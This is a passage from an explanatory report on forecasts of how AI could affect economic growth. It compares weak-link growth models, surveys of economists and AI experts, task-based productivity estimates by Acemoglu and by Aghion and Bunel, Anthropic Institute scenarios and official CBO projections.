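All of this evidence comes from before AI could do much cognitive work. Firms may be able to redesign a product or workplace so that it no longer needs a scarce task, as factory owners did when electric motors replaced belts. Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks, so they account for new ways to do each task but not for tasks being removed. Still, firms reorganised work throughout the period the studies cover, and the measured elasticity stayed below 1. For reorganisation to overcome the weak links, AI would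 have to make it much easier than earlier technologies did, which is possible, but there is little evidence for it so far.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the growth accounting but objects to using the model to predict the effects of AI, because new ideas in the model improve all tasks, whereas real firms would direct research at the tasks holding them back. Firms have a strong incentive to do this because weak links are expensive. But the incentive was also strong between 1950 and 2023, when firms automated only about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and slightly fewer after 2000. Since the incentive already existed, Coey's argument needs AI to make the hard tasks easier to automate.

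His objection to the idea production function is stronger. AI might make it easier to search and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and Φ is so close to 1 that a small increase in φ would push it above 1. In the version of the model that matches the private economy, raising φ alone from −2 to −1.5 increases Φ from 0.95 to 1.14. Coey admits that the evidence for such a change is still anecdotal. The model also does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI systems that speed up AI research in particular.

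Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model, with their own investment and their own rate of growth. Machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they learn to do, so this would change less than it might seem, unless digital workers learned many of the remaining tasks at once. He also suggests that people and AI might do the hard tasks together. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by judgement. If AI helped nurses or electricians to improve by 2 percent a year, the weak links would hold growth back much less, even if machines never took over those jobs.

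Potlogea and Ho used Epoch AI's GATE model, where σ is about 0.6, and reached a different conclusion about Baumol effects. Slow tasks held growth back less than they had expected, and even much tighter bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration. In a separate run, they kept the default σ and switched on all three of the model's optional features that slow growth, and growth still passed 30 percent a year around the point of full automation. They acknowledge that GATE leaves out the time firms need to adopt new technology and the robots needed for manual work, which are two of the main reasons to expect bottlenecks.

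The difference between GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model comes partly from σ and partly from the speed of automation. Suppose tasks that account for 30 percent of costs become infinitely productive. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output rises by 71 percent if σ is 0.6 and by 17 percent if it is 0.3. Spread over five years, those gains add about 11 and 3 percentage points to annual growth. Spread over fifty years, they add 1.1 and 0.3. Weak links limit the size of the gain, but even a limited gain produces fast growth for a time if it arrives quickly.

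In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) have since described a scenario of this kind, an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. In their modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point. Unlike the simple formula, their model includes innovation and lets displaced workers look for other jobs. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Jones (2026) discloses in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his essay, that he went on leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic. The company approached him after he had finished the essay, which already allowed for growth of more than 5 percent a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links.

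### Must some tasks stay human for good?

If machines can never do some essential tasks, growth cannot explode, whatever the value of Φ. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which 5 percent of tasks always need people. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in the other tasks would eventually make output about 3.6 times as large. After that, output per person would grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks, 0.5 percent a year in the model. If machines eventually learn every task, the economy becomes a version of Y = AK with a rising A, and growth explodes.

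We cannot tell from the historical record which of these futures to expect, because an economy that has automated 81 percent of its tasks looks the same whether or not the last 5 percent can be automated. Jones and Tonetti therefore choose the share of permanently human tasks for illustration rather than estimating it. Their examples of work that people will probably do for at least several more decades include calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal.

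The blog Bayesian Investor disputes this list. It expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and argues that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main limit on robots. On this view σ stops mattering once machines do the work, so the debate should be about how soon general-purpose robots arrive. Jones and Tonetti's own formula supports the emphasis on speed. Moving from the whole economy's automation rate to the computer industry's raises Φ from about 1 to about 2, while increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises it only to 1.3.

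The evidence for such an early date is weaker. Bayesian Investor relies on the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured mostly on software, and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after robot cars finished the American military's 2005 desert race. But Bayesian Investor is right that Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

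Some tasks on the list would not hold growth back even if people always did them. Professional sport, which Jones and Tonetti also include, is supplementary work in Restrepo's sense because it does not limit how many power stations or chip factories the economy builds.

Weak links other than human labour could also hold growth back. Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist adds the slow pace of organisational and political change to the familiar limits of land and natural resources. Investment would ease an energy shortage, because machines could build more power stations, but it does not ease a shortage of workers in the same way and might do little to speed up planning decisions.

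## How soon could faster growth arrive, and why do the dates differ?

Most of the growth models do not predict when growth would speed up, and the few that do depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI improves and spreads. Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, considers what might happen by 2100, so nothing in the next few years could prove them wrong. Some people who build AI expect much faster growth far sooner, while official forecasters expect ordinary growth for as far ahead as they look.

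*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes several of the boldest predictions and suggests 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline. The table lists those predictions alongside some more moderate ones.

| Who | When they said it | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | 2024 | Could reach 30 percent or more | The decade ahead |
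| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | February 2026 | Could reach 10–15 percent | No year given |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | 2026 | Repeated doublings of the economy | The 2030s |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | September 2026 | About 4 percent in the US, "maybe even more" | 2027 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder | October 2026 | 15 percent in an extreme scenario | By 2030 |
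| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 4–5 percent | The next 10–15 years |
| Gad Levanon, economist | November 2026 | 3–4 percent if there is no recession | Through 2031 |
| CBO | 2026 | 1.8 percent | 2027 and 2028 |

Several of these figures are less certain than they look. Amodei admitted that there is no scientific way to calculate whether growth would be 5, 10 or 15 percent, according to *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko*, an article in the Czech business publication e15. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that Clark was describing the most extreme of Anthropic's three scenarios, in which the American economy reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, 32 percent more than it would without AI. In the modest scenario it reaches $34.1 trillion, only 1.6 percent more. Clark conceded that $44 trillion sounded far-fetched.

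Musk's guess of 4 percent US growth, reported in The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*, has the nearest date. He had earlier predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, according to *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. One year at 4 percent would be weak evidence about long-run growth, because US growth exceeded that rate in the third quarter of 2025 and almost stopped in the fourth.

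The growth Levanon forecasts, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), would be a clear break with recent experience, though well short of what the AI companies' leaders describe. A chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which Moneywise describes, shows American income per person growing by 1.9 percent a year to 2050, or by 2.1 percent with a reasonable boost from AI. Two more lines represent a singularity, one good and one bad.

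In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) lists fourteen studies from March 2023 to September 2025 that estimate how much AI will add to annual growth. The estimates range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points, and twelve are below 3. The two outliers are Korinek and Suh's 18 percent and the 30 percent from Epoch AI's GATE model, both from simulations of full or nearly full automation. Cunningham also quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, who does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent a year over the next ten years. Those who expect double-digit growth soon are mostly AI insiders, and few of them have published a model that gives a date.

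### Five conditions

Moll and Imas accept most of what the believers say about AI. They think its abilities have already begun to grow explosively, and they agree that nothing in growth theory limits growth to single-digit rates. They show that a modified version of Solow's model, with ordinary-looking numbers, can produce a short-term growth explosion. Their doubts concern the next 10 to 15 years, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

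They argue that double-digit growth in that period requires all of the following:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself grows explosively.

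These five conditions are likely to hold or fail together, because an AI that could do most jobs could probably do most research as well. The chance of all five could therefore be nearly as high as the chance of the least likely one. Treating the conditions in such a list as independent can make any prediction look unlikely. If these five were independent and each had a 70 percent chance, all of them would hold only 17 percent of the time.

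Moll and Imas also suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then naming a growth rate. Doubling income in that time would take average growth of 4.7 percent a year. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent over the next ten.

### Automating the whole economy quickly

History is the main reason to expect delay. Cunningham summarizes an estimate by Aghion and Bunel that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, and an assumption by Goldman Sachs that productivity booms begin about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted the technology. Under the Goldman Sachs assumption, the date depends on what counts as the breakthrough. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the boom would start in the early 2040s, too late for double-digit growth within 15 years. Counting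 from the advances in neural networks around 2012, it would start in the early 2030s.

Companies also have to make a capable system work in their business. In *AI and growth*, a Clark Center poll of economists, Acemoglu answered a question about growth over the next ten years by saying that applications take time to perfect and that complex organisations then take time to adopt them. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously but does not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

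The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI progress will spread evenly between jobs. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he asks whether intelligence consists of a few general abilities or many specific ones. If it consists of a few, an AI that became brilliant at mathematics and programming would soon be good at everything. If it consists of many, developers would have to work through the economy one field at a time, starting with those where a computer can easily check the answer. Hanson thinks the second is more likely. He also points out that programmers' total pay has not noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. This is weak evidence, because total pay would rise only if customers responded to cheaper software by buying a great deal more of it.

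Regulation could slow adoption further. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by more than 30 percent, assuming those rules halved what AI could do in the work they cover. A loss of that size would matter less to someone who expects very fast growth, since cutting 15 percent growth by a third would still leave 10 percent. Laws that kept people in charge of whole professions would slow growth more.

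Many believers reply that advanced AI would be like millions of extra workers, whom firms could hire without the rebuilding that electric motors required. Moll and Imas reject this comparison. Believers also reply that growth could speed up long before automation reached the whole economy, as it did in Potlogea and Ho's simulations. But those simulations leave out the time firms need to adopt a technology, which is the point in dispute.

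### Spending on what machines make

Even quick automation may not produce rapid growth if people spend most of their money on other products. Moll and Imas mention three kinds that could take up that spending: the output of messy jobs that machines handle badly, goods that people value because another person provides them, and anything that depends on scarce physical inputs.

*From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), a column by the leader of an Oxford research group, gives a simple version of the argument. Manufacturing, law, banking and similar professions make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies. If AI doubled their productivity, he calculates, total output would rise by only 20 percent, or 1.8 percentage points a year over ten years, because AI would do little for child care, care of the elderly, construction or hospitality. Even this assumes customers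 want twice as much from the affected industries. If the elasticity of substitution between those industries and the rest of the economy were 0.5, and nobody changed jobs, total output would rise by 11 percent.

Acemoglu expects people who lose easy tasks to AI to move into health care, education and the skilled trades, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. They would add to output there, but AI would contribute little to their new work, so economy-wide productivity would barely change.

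These estimates assume that AI will not learn the hard tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same objection to the idea that people will refuse goods and services made by AI, which they think fails to take seriously an AI that can flexibly replace people across a wide range of work. Care of the elderly would stop being a weak link if robots became good at it and old people accepted them. Whether that could happen within 15 years is much less clear than whether it could happen eventually.

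Erdil and Besiroglu similarly object that people who argue from physical limits seldom estimate how much growth those limits would allow. For example, a shortage of energy or minerals that stopped the economy at 100 times its present size would still leave room for 33 years of growth at 15 percent a year. Predictions about the 2030s depend more on how fast people can build power stations, chip factories and robots.

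Money may not be the main obstacle. The United States has about 165 million workers. Replacing a tenth of them with robots, one per worker at $100,000 each, would cost $1.65 trillion, less than the $2.4 trillion that the Oxford columnist says is going into the AI build-out. But no manufacturer makes robots in anything like those numbers, and most robots still can't do the work.

### Buyers, investors and hackers

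Automation can lower wages without reducing total spending, because the owners of the machines receive the money instead and can spend it on themselves or on more machines. The writer Martin Ford, quoted in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, thinks that full automation would destroy its own market, because the people who buy most products also earn wages by making them. His worry applies when owners neither spend nor invest what they earn, which could happen in a slump but is harder to imagine while AI is highly profitable.

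The amount of investment is a more serious constraint. In the Y = AK economy, growing at rate g requires investing a share (g + δ)/A of output. If a dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year and 5 percent of capital wears out annually, growth of 10 percent requires investing 37.5 percent of output, nearly twice the usual share in rich countries. If a dollar of capital produces 80 cents, less than 19 percent is enough. The required investment therefore depends on how productive the new machines turn out to be, and nobody has a good estimate of that for an economy of robots and AI workers.

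Financing is already getting harder. According to the brokerage Dolat Capital, as reported in the Tribune, AI companies now fund part of their investment with debt while bond yields are rising, and they have not yet shown that revenue will grow fast enough. Hanson thinks revenue has levelled off far below the level needed to cover the spending. The Oxford columnist treats a crash as certain.

A believer would answer that AI revenue today comes mostly from helping people work, and that the market for replacing them is much larger. Labour earns about 58 percent of income in American private business, so in a $34 trillion economy a tenth of all pay would be about $2 trillion a year. AI companies would collect only part of that, because competition would pass much of the saving on to their customers. A crash before AI could do the work would delay faster growth, since developers need the money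 to build AI that can.

In October 2026 attackers exploited PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. In a conversation with the economist Paul Krugman (2026, *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues*), the investor Azeem Azhar compares that attack to the first outbreak of Covid-19 in Wuhan. He says that AI systems can now quickly find many weaknesses and combine them in ways that people would not think of. He adds that software companies escaped any safety testing for 50 or 60 years.

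Only a great deal of such damage would change the growth rate for long. If an economy growing at 15 percent lost 5 percent of its output to an attack, growth that year would drop to about 9 percent, but the average over ten years would still be 14.4 percent. Holding growth down to 10 percent would take a new loss of more than 4 percent of output every year. Azhar also notes that the internet's loose organisation has let programmers repair it quickly after most attacks. Attacks could do more harm by making firms afraid to connect AI to their payments, power supplies or customer records, which would slow adoption.

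### Automated research

The last condition is that AI makes technology itself grow explosively. Judging by Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent threshold, partial automation could be enough to accelerate growth eventually, but new chips take so long to manufacture that the acceleration might not come within 15 years.

Some evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up. Hanson mentions a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic has recently been improving its models about twice as fast as before. He does not accept that this shows an accelerating trend, and thinks it could instead be a single jump or a sign that the tests have become too easy.

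The fifth condition, faster research, may not be necessary. In GATE, growth passes 30 percent a year even though technology outside AI never improves, so someone confident in the first three conditions could expect faster growth without the fifth. Faster research matters much more if automation is only partial or machines are expensive.

### Is the dispute about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham concluded in 2025 that forecasts differ because people disagree about how quickly AI will improve, although they broadly agree on the economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested this with a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute and reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

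They surveyed people between October 2025 and February 2026, and the questions took about eight hours to answer. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy), 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Everyone gave a probability for each of three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
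- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that human drivers can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent.

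Respondents then forecast total GDP growth, first given everything they knew and then assuming the rapid scenario came true. The table gives the median forecast for each group.

| Group | Forecasts used | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 64 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 47 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
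| Superforecasters | 35 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 261 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All four groups expect growth below 4 percent this decade, even with rapid AI progress. Their forecasts differ more by the late 2040s, but the AI experts' 5.3 percent is still about half the rate Amodei has in mind. The typical AI expert gave roughly a 10 percent chance that growth would exceed 9.3 percent in that period if AI advances rapidly. The economists' ordinary forecast of 2.5 percent is a little optimistic. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine official and private forecasts for 2025 to 2029, and eight of them were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

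Economists expected machines better than people at most tasks to add only about one percentage point to growth. The reason they gave most often was slow and uneven adoption, and many compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. In the rapid scenario, they expected generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024, and to reach 62 percent only by 2050. They also expected the share of workers in care and services to rise from 46 percent to 57 percent by 2050, which matches Acemoglu's account of where displaced workers will go.

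People leaving work accounts for some of the missing growth. Economists expected that if AI advances rapidly, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall and ageing and other trends for the rest. They expected labour productivity to be growing by 4 percent a year by then, faster than total output. They also attributed the missing growth to ageing populations, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. According to the Czech article, the American labour force grew by 0.7 percent a year between 2008 and 2025, but that growth is now approaching zero, and AI would have to add about 0.7 points to annual GDP growth to make up for it.

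Karger and colleagues broke down the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 by source. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 84 percent. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy accounted for 16 percent, and disagreement about how fast AI would improve accounted for only 0.3 percent. The figures for the late 2040s were similar.

This does not settle the argument with Cunningham, because the survey may have missed the people he had in mind. Karger and colleagues approached 4,866 experts and had a final sample of 121. They acknowledge that the sample may not include the most extreme views about AI, and that people who chose the same scenario may have imagined different AI systems. The survey also displayed historical growth figures prominently, which could have pulled forecasts closer to past rates. A separate panel in February 2026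 thought rapid progress more likely than these respondents did, yet its economic forecasts were almost the same, which suggests that beliefs about AI do not fully explain differences in growth forecasts.

Moll and Imas are as enthusiastic about AI's abilities as many people in the industry, but they reject forecasts of double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth is only about a point above what surveyed economists forecast for a world of rapid AI progress, and at least five points below Amodei's figures.

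Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay by a sceptic, suggests that the two sides begin from different assumptions about what is normal, which would explain why years of argument have changed so few minds. Economists usually begin with 150 years of steady growth and want strong evidence before they expect a break. Besiroglu begins with the much longer record since the invention of farming, by which another acceleration would be fairly normal. He also points out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. But those countries could copy machines and methods from elsewhere, whereas the richest economies would need AI to invent new methods as well as put them to work.

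## How are ten-year forecasts of AI's effect on GDP made?

To forecast AI's effect on GDP over the next ten years, economists usually estimate what share of the economy's work AI will change and how much it will save on that work, then multiply the two. They mostly don't use the growth models behind the bolder predictions. The calculation is simple enough that readers can see which estimate makes one forecast ten times as large as another.

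### From a cheaper task to a richer economy

Suppose a country spends 1 percent of its GDP on translation, and new software lets translators do the same work for 10 percent less. Labor and equipment that cost 0.1 percent of GDP are then free for other uses. In a competitive economy they earn about as much there as they did in translation, so total output rises by about 0.1 percent.

The economist Charles Hulten proved a general version of this in 1978. For many tasks at once, Hulten's theorem gives

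TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (the task's share of GDP × the proportional fall in its cost)

Forecasters usually work with averages, which shortens the formula to

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP that AI affects × average cost saving

The formula contains no elasticity of substitution. In the translation example, the exact gain is 0.10 percent if the elasticity between translation and everything else is 0.5, and 0.11 percent if it is 2. A forecaster who expects small savings can therefore ignore the argument about weak links.

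The approximation fails when savings are large. If translation became 90 percent cheaper, the formula would give a gain of 0.9 percent. The exact gain would be 1.4 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and 9 percent at an elasticity of 2, because people would buy far more translation at the higher elasticity.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the formula with four numbers to estimate how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, explain where he found those numbers, and MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the values he chose.

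1. **Tasks exposed to AI: 20 percent of GDP.** Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 which tasks a language model could help people do in significantly less time.
2. **Exposed tasks worth automating within ten years: 23 percent.** Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images. At the prices of the time, they found, it would pay American firms to use it in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do.
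3. **Labour cost saved on those tasks: 27 percent.** This is the average of two studies, which found a gain of 40 percent for analysts and 14 percent for customer-service workers.
4. **Labour's share of the cost: 53.5 percent.** AI saves wages, and wages are only part of what these tasks cost.

AI would then be worth using in 4.6 percent of the economy (20 percent × 23 percent) and would cut costs there by 14.4 percent (27 percent × 53.5 percent). The result is

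0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Total factor productivity (TFP) would be 0.66 percent higher after ten years than without AI. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, and the whole gain equals four months of growth at 2 percent.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy for it to learn, and it will probably save less on harder ones. Lichtenberg (2026) still gives Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55 percent over the decade in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*.

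Faster adoption would not raise the forecast much. If firms used AI in every exposed task, the gain would be 2.9 percent over ten years. If they used it in every task in the economy, with the same saving on each, the gain would be 14.4 percent, or about 1.4 points a year. Double-digit annual growth would therefore require AI to save much more than 27 percent of labour costs, or to affect growth in some way the formula leaves out.

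### How Aghion and Bunel got ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion also co-wrote the first model in which AI causes a singularity, but this calculation does not use that theory. The MIT Stone Center presents the two estimates side by side.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
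| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |
| TFP gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | About 10 |

No single change is enormous, but their effects multiply. Changing only exposure, to 60 percent, would raise Acemoglu's estimate to 2.0 percent. Changing only the share worth automating would raise it to 1.4 percent, and changing only the saving would raise it to 1.0 percent. The labour share hardly matters, and the 57 percent is his own earlier figure.

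The 60 percent figure comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who measured exposure by the abilities jobs require rather than by their individual tasks. It is the weakest of the new numbers because AI may have many of the abilities a nurse or a shop manager needs without being able to do most of their work. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that the exposed share of GDP is about the same as the exposed share of tasks. They cite another study that assessed individual tasks and estimated exposure at 18.5 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure.

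But 20 percent now looks low for a ten-year forecast. Korinek and colleagues use a measure of the tasks for which people already use Claude at work. In late 2025 these tasks made up about 14 percent of the economy's work, even though the measure gives half weight to uses where AI assists a person. People use Claude for only some of the work in those tasks, so AI is not yet doing 14 percent of all work. Still, the figure suggests that the exposed share will pass 20 percent well within ten years.

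Aghion and Bunel make a stronger case about how many tasks are worth automating. Keeping the share at 23 percent for ten years assumes that AI won't get cheaper. If the cost of computing falls by 22 percent a year, an estimate they use, the share would rise to about 50 percent within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 percent. Both figures still come from the study of computer vision, and the share may grow differently for language models.

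To estimate the saving, they add a study in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu left it out because it tested one very narrow task. They also count the gain in customer service as 25 percent instead of 14, because workers became more productive over their first few months with the AI assistant. These choices are reasonable, but all three studies measured jobs in which AI was already known to help.

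When Aghion and Bunel vary every input across its plausible range, their estimates of AI's contribution to productivity growth run from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The low end is Acemoglu's estimate. Their central estimate would more than double France's expected productivity growth of 0.5 percent a year.

They also tried a method that uses no information about tasks. European labour productivity grew by 1.8 percent a year before the First World War and by 3.1 percent between 1921 and 1932, as factories switched to electric power. If AI did the same, it would add 1.3 points a year. American productivity growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent when computers and the internet spread in the late 1990s, which would imply a gain of 0.8 points. This method assumes that AI will raise productivity growth as much as electricity or computers did, which is much of what the forecast is supposed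 to estimate.

In the same data, the extra growth was temporary. European productivity growth fell back to 1.4 percent after 1932, and American growth fell to 1.0 percent after 2007. Aghion and Bunel also expect AI's effect on the production of goods and services to add to growth only until the whole economy has adopted it. This would be a level effect, meaning that it would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

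*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) applies the method to each of 65 American industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Gains are largest in services that depend on expert knowledge and smallest in manual work. A policy brief from SUERF, a European research network, summarises the same team's estimates for the G7. In the United States and Britain, AI would raise labour productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points a year with slow adoption and 1.3 with fast adoption. In Italy and Japan, where AI can help with less of the work, the range is 0.2 to 0.8.

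### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

The Anthropic Institute published Korinek and colleagues' scenarios in September 2026. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in what people expect of AI. Korinek and colleagues say the views are their own. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions.

In their model, the economy's work is made up of individual tasks, such as reviewing one contract. Either a worker or a machine does each task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. AI can affect only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. When firms use AI for a task, it either makes the worker faster or does the task alone.

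Every scenario starts from the same estimate that in mid-2026, AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it about 10 percent of the time on those tasks. The scenarios differ in how far AI spreads by the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
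| Share of AI's work that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the model, GDP grows by 2 percent a year without AI. The modest scenario has inputs close to Acemoglu's and a similar gain in TFP, but the gain arrives by 2030 instead of over ten years. Even the substantial scenario would be unusual, since American growth peaked at 4.7 percent during the internet boom of the 1990s.

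The extreme scenario is too large for Hulten's approximation to be accurate. Multiplying the scenario's inputs gives a TFP gain of 15.5 percent, while the exact solution gives 13.0 percent before adding any gains from research. The approximation ignores how tasks that AI has not reached become weak links that limit the overall gain.

GDP rises much more than TFP because machines take over work from people, and firms have to buy the machines. In the extreme scenario, the country has 56 percent more capital at the start of 2030 than it would have had without AI. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 times yearly output, so the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP. The country would have to add most of it after 2027. Rich countries usually invest about a fifth of their output each year, and much of that replaces worn-out capital.

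Korinek and colleagues defend a generous assumption about investment by pointing out that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance around the world and build in a year or two. They also tested less generous assumptions. If capital responds a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher instead of 32 percent. That is still far beyond historical experience, but the size of the gain depends heavily on investment. Even the substantial scenario needs extra capital worth about half a year of GDP.

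The inputs for 2030 are assumptions, though Korinek and colleagues base them on evidence where they can. Their figures of 20 and 50 percent for the share of tasks affected are near the low and high ends of ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so experts can get very different answers from a single set of ratings. The productivity gains for 2026 come from field trials and leading firms, and are about a quarter as large as an estimate from conversations with Claude. Using the lower figure works against the interest of Anthropic, which makes Claude. The 123 percent gain in the extreme scenario is a guess about much better AI.

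To measure public expectations, they surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran the answers of the 3,259 who replied to every relevant question through the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent by 2030, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 10 percent. But when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for a growth forecast, the median was 2.4 percent a year for 2025 to 2029. People may not connect their expectations for AI with their expectations for the economy, or the model may overestimate the growth that their expectations for AI imply. The amount of investment the model requires is a reason to suspect that it does overestimate growth.

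### Why faster research adds so little by 2030

The model includes research, but research contributes almost nothing to the gains. Korinek and colleagues assume the country spends the same share of GDP on research with or without AI, so AI raises research spending only by raising GDP. In the extreme scenario, research spending is about a third higher by 2030, and the stock of ideas grows by 2.0 percent a year instead of 1.7.

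In the model, a few years of slightly faster growth leave the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. Even if research spending stayed a third higher forever, the stock would end up only about 10 percent larger, because the model uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Korinek and colleagues call these effects "likely a lower bound". In their model, physical tasks still slow research down, and new ideas make people more productive but never improve AI itself. The model therefore cannot produce the feedback between AI and research that leads to explosive growth in Davidson and colleagues' work.

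The scenarios may still include some of that feedback indirectly. Korinek and colleagues choose in advance how quickly AI's productivity gains will grow, and they say this choice can include any gains from AI improving itself. The extreme scenario could therefore describe a world in which AI research has sped up a great deal, but Korinek and colleagues do not model how that would happen or how long it would last.

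### What official forecasters assume

Official forecasters start from the trend and make a small allowance for AI. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average real GDP growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, this projection includes AI raising productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points. If that happens every year, output will be about 1 percent higher after ten years, much closer to Acemoglu's estimate than to Aghion and Bunel's. Growth stays at 1.8 percent in CBO's projection partly because slow growth in the labour supply counteracts AI's contribution.

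According to *AI's phony war?*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, the Federal Reserve projects growth below 2 percent for the next decade, and Goldman Sachs, one of the more optimistic banks, expects only slightly more than 2 percent. The Fed's projection does not separate out AI. Goldman's economists estimated in 2023 that AI could raise labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, but the bank expects that boom to start years after the technology appears.

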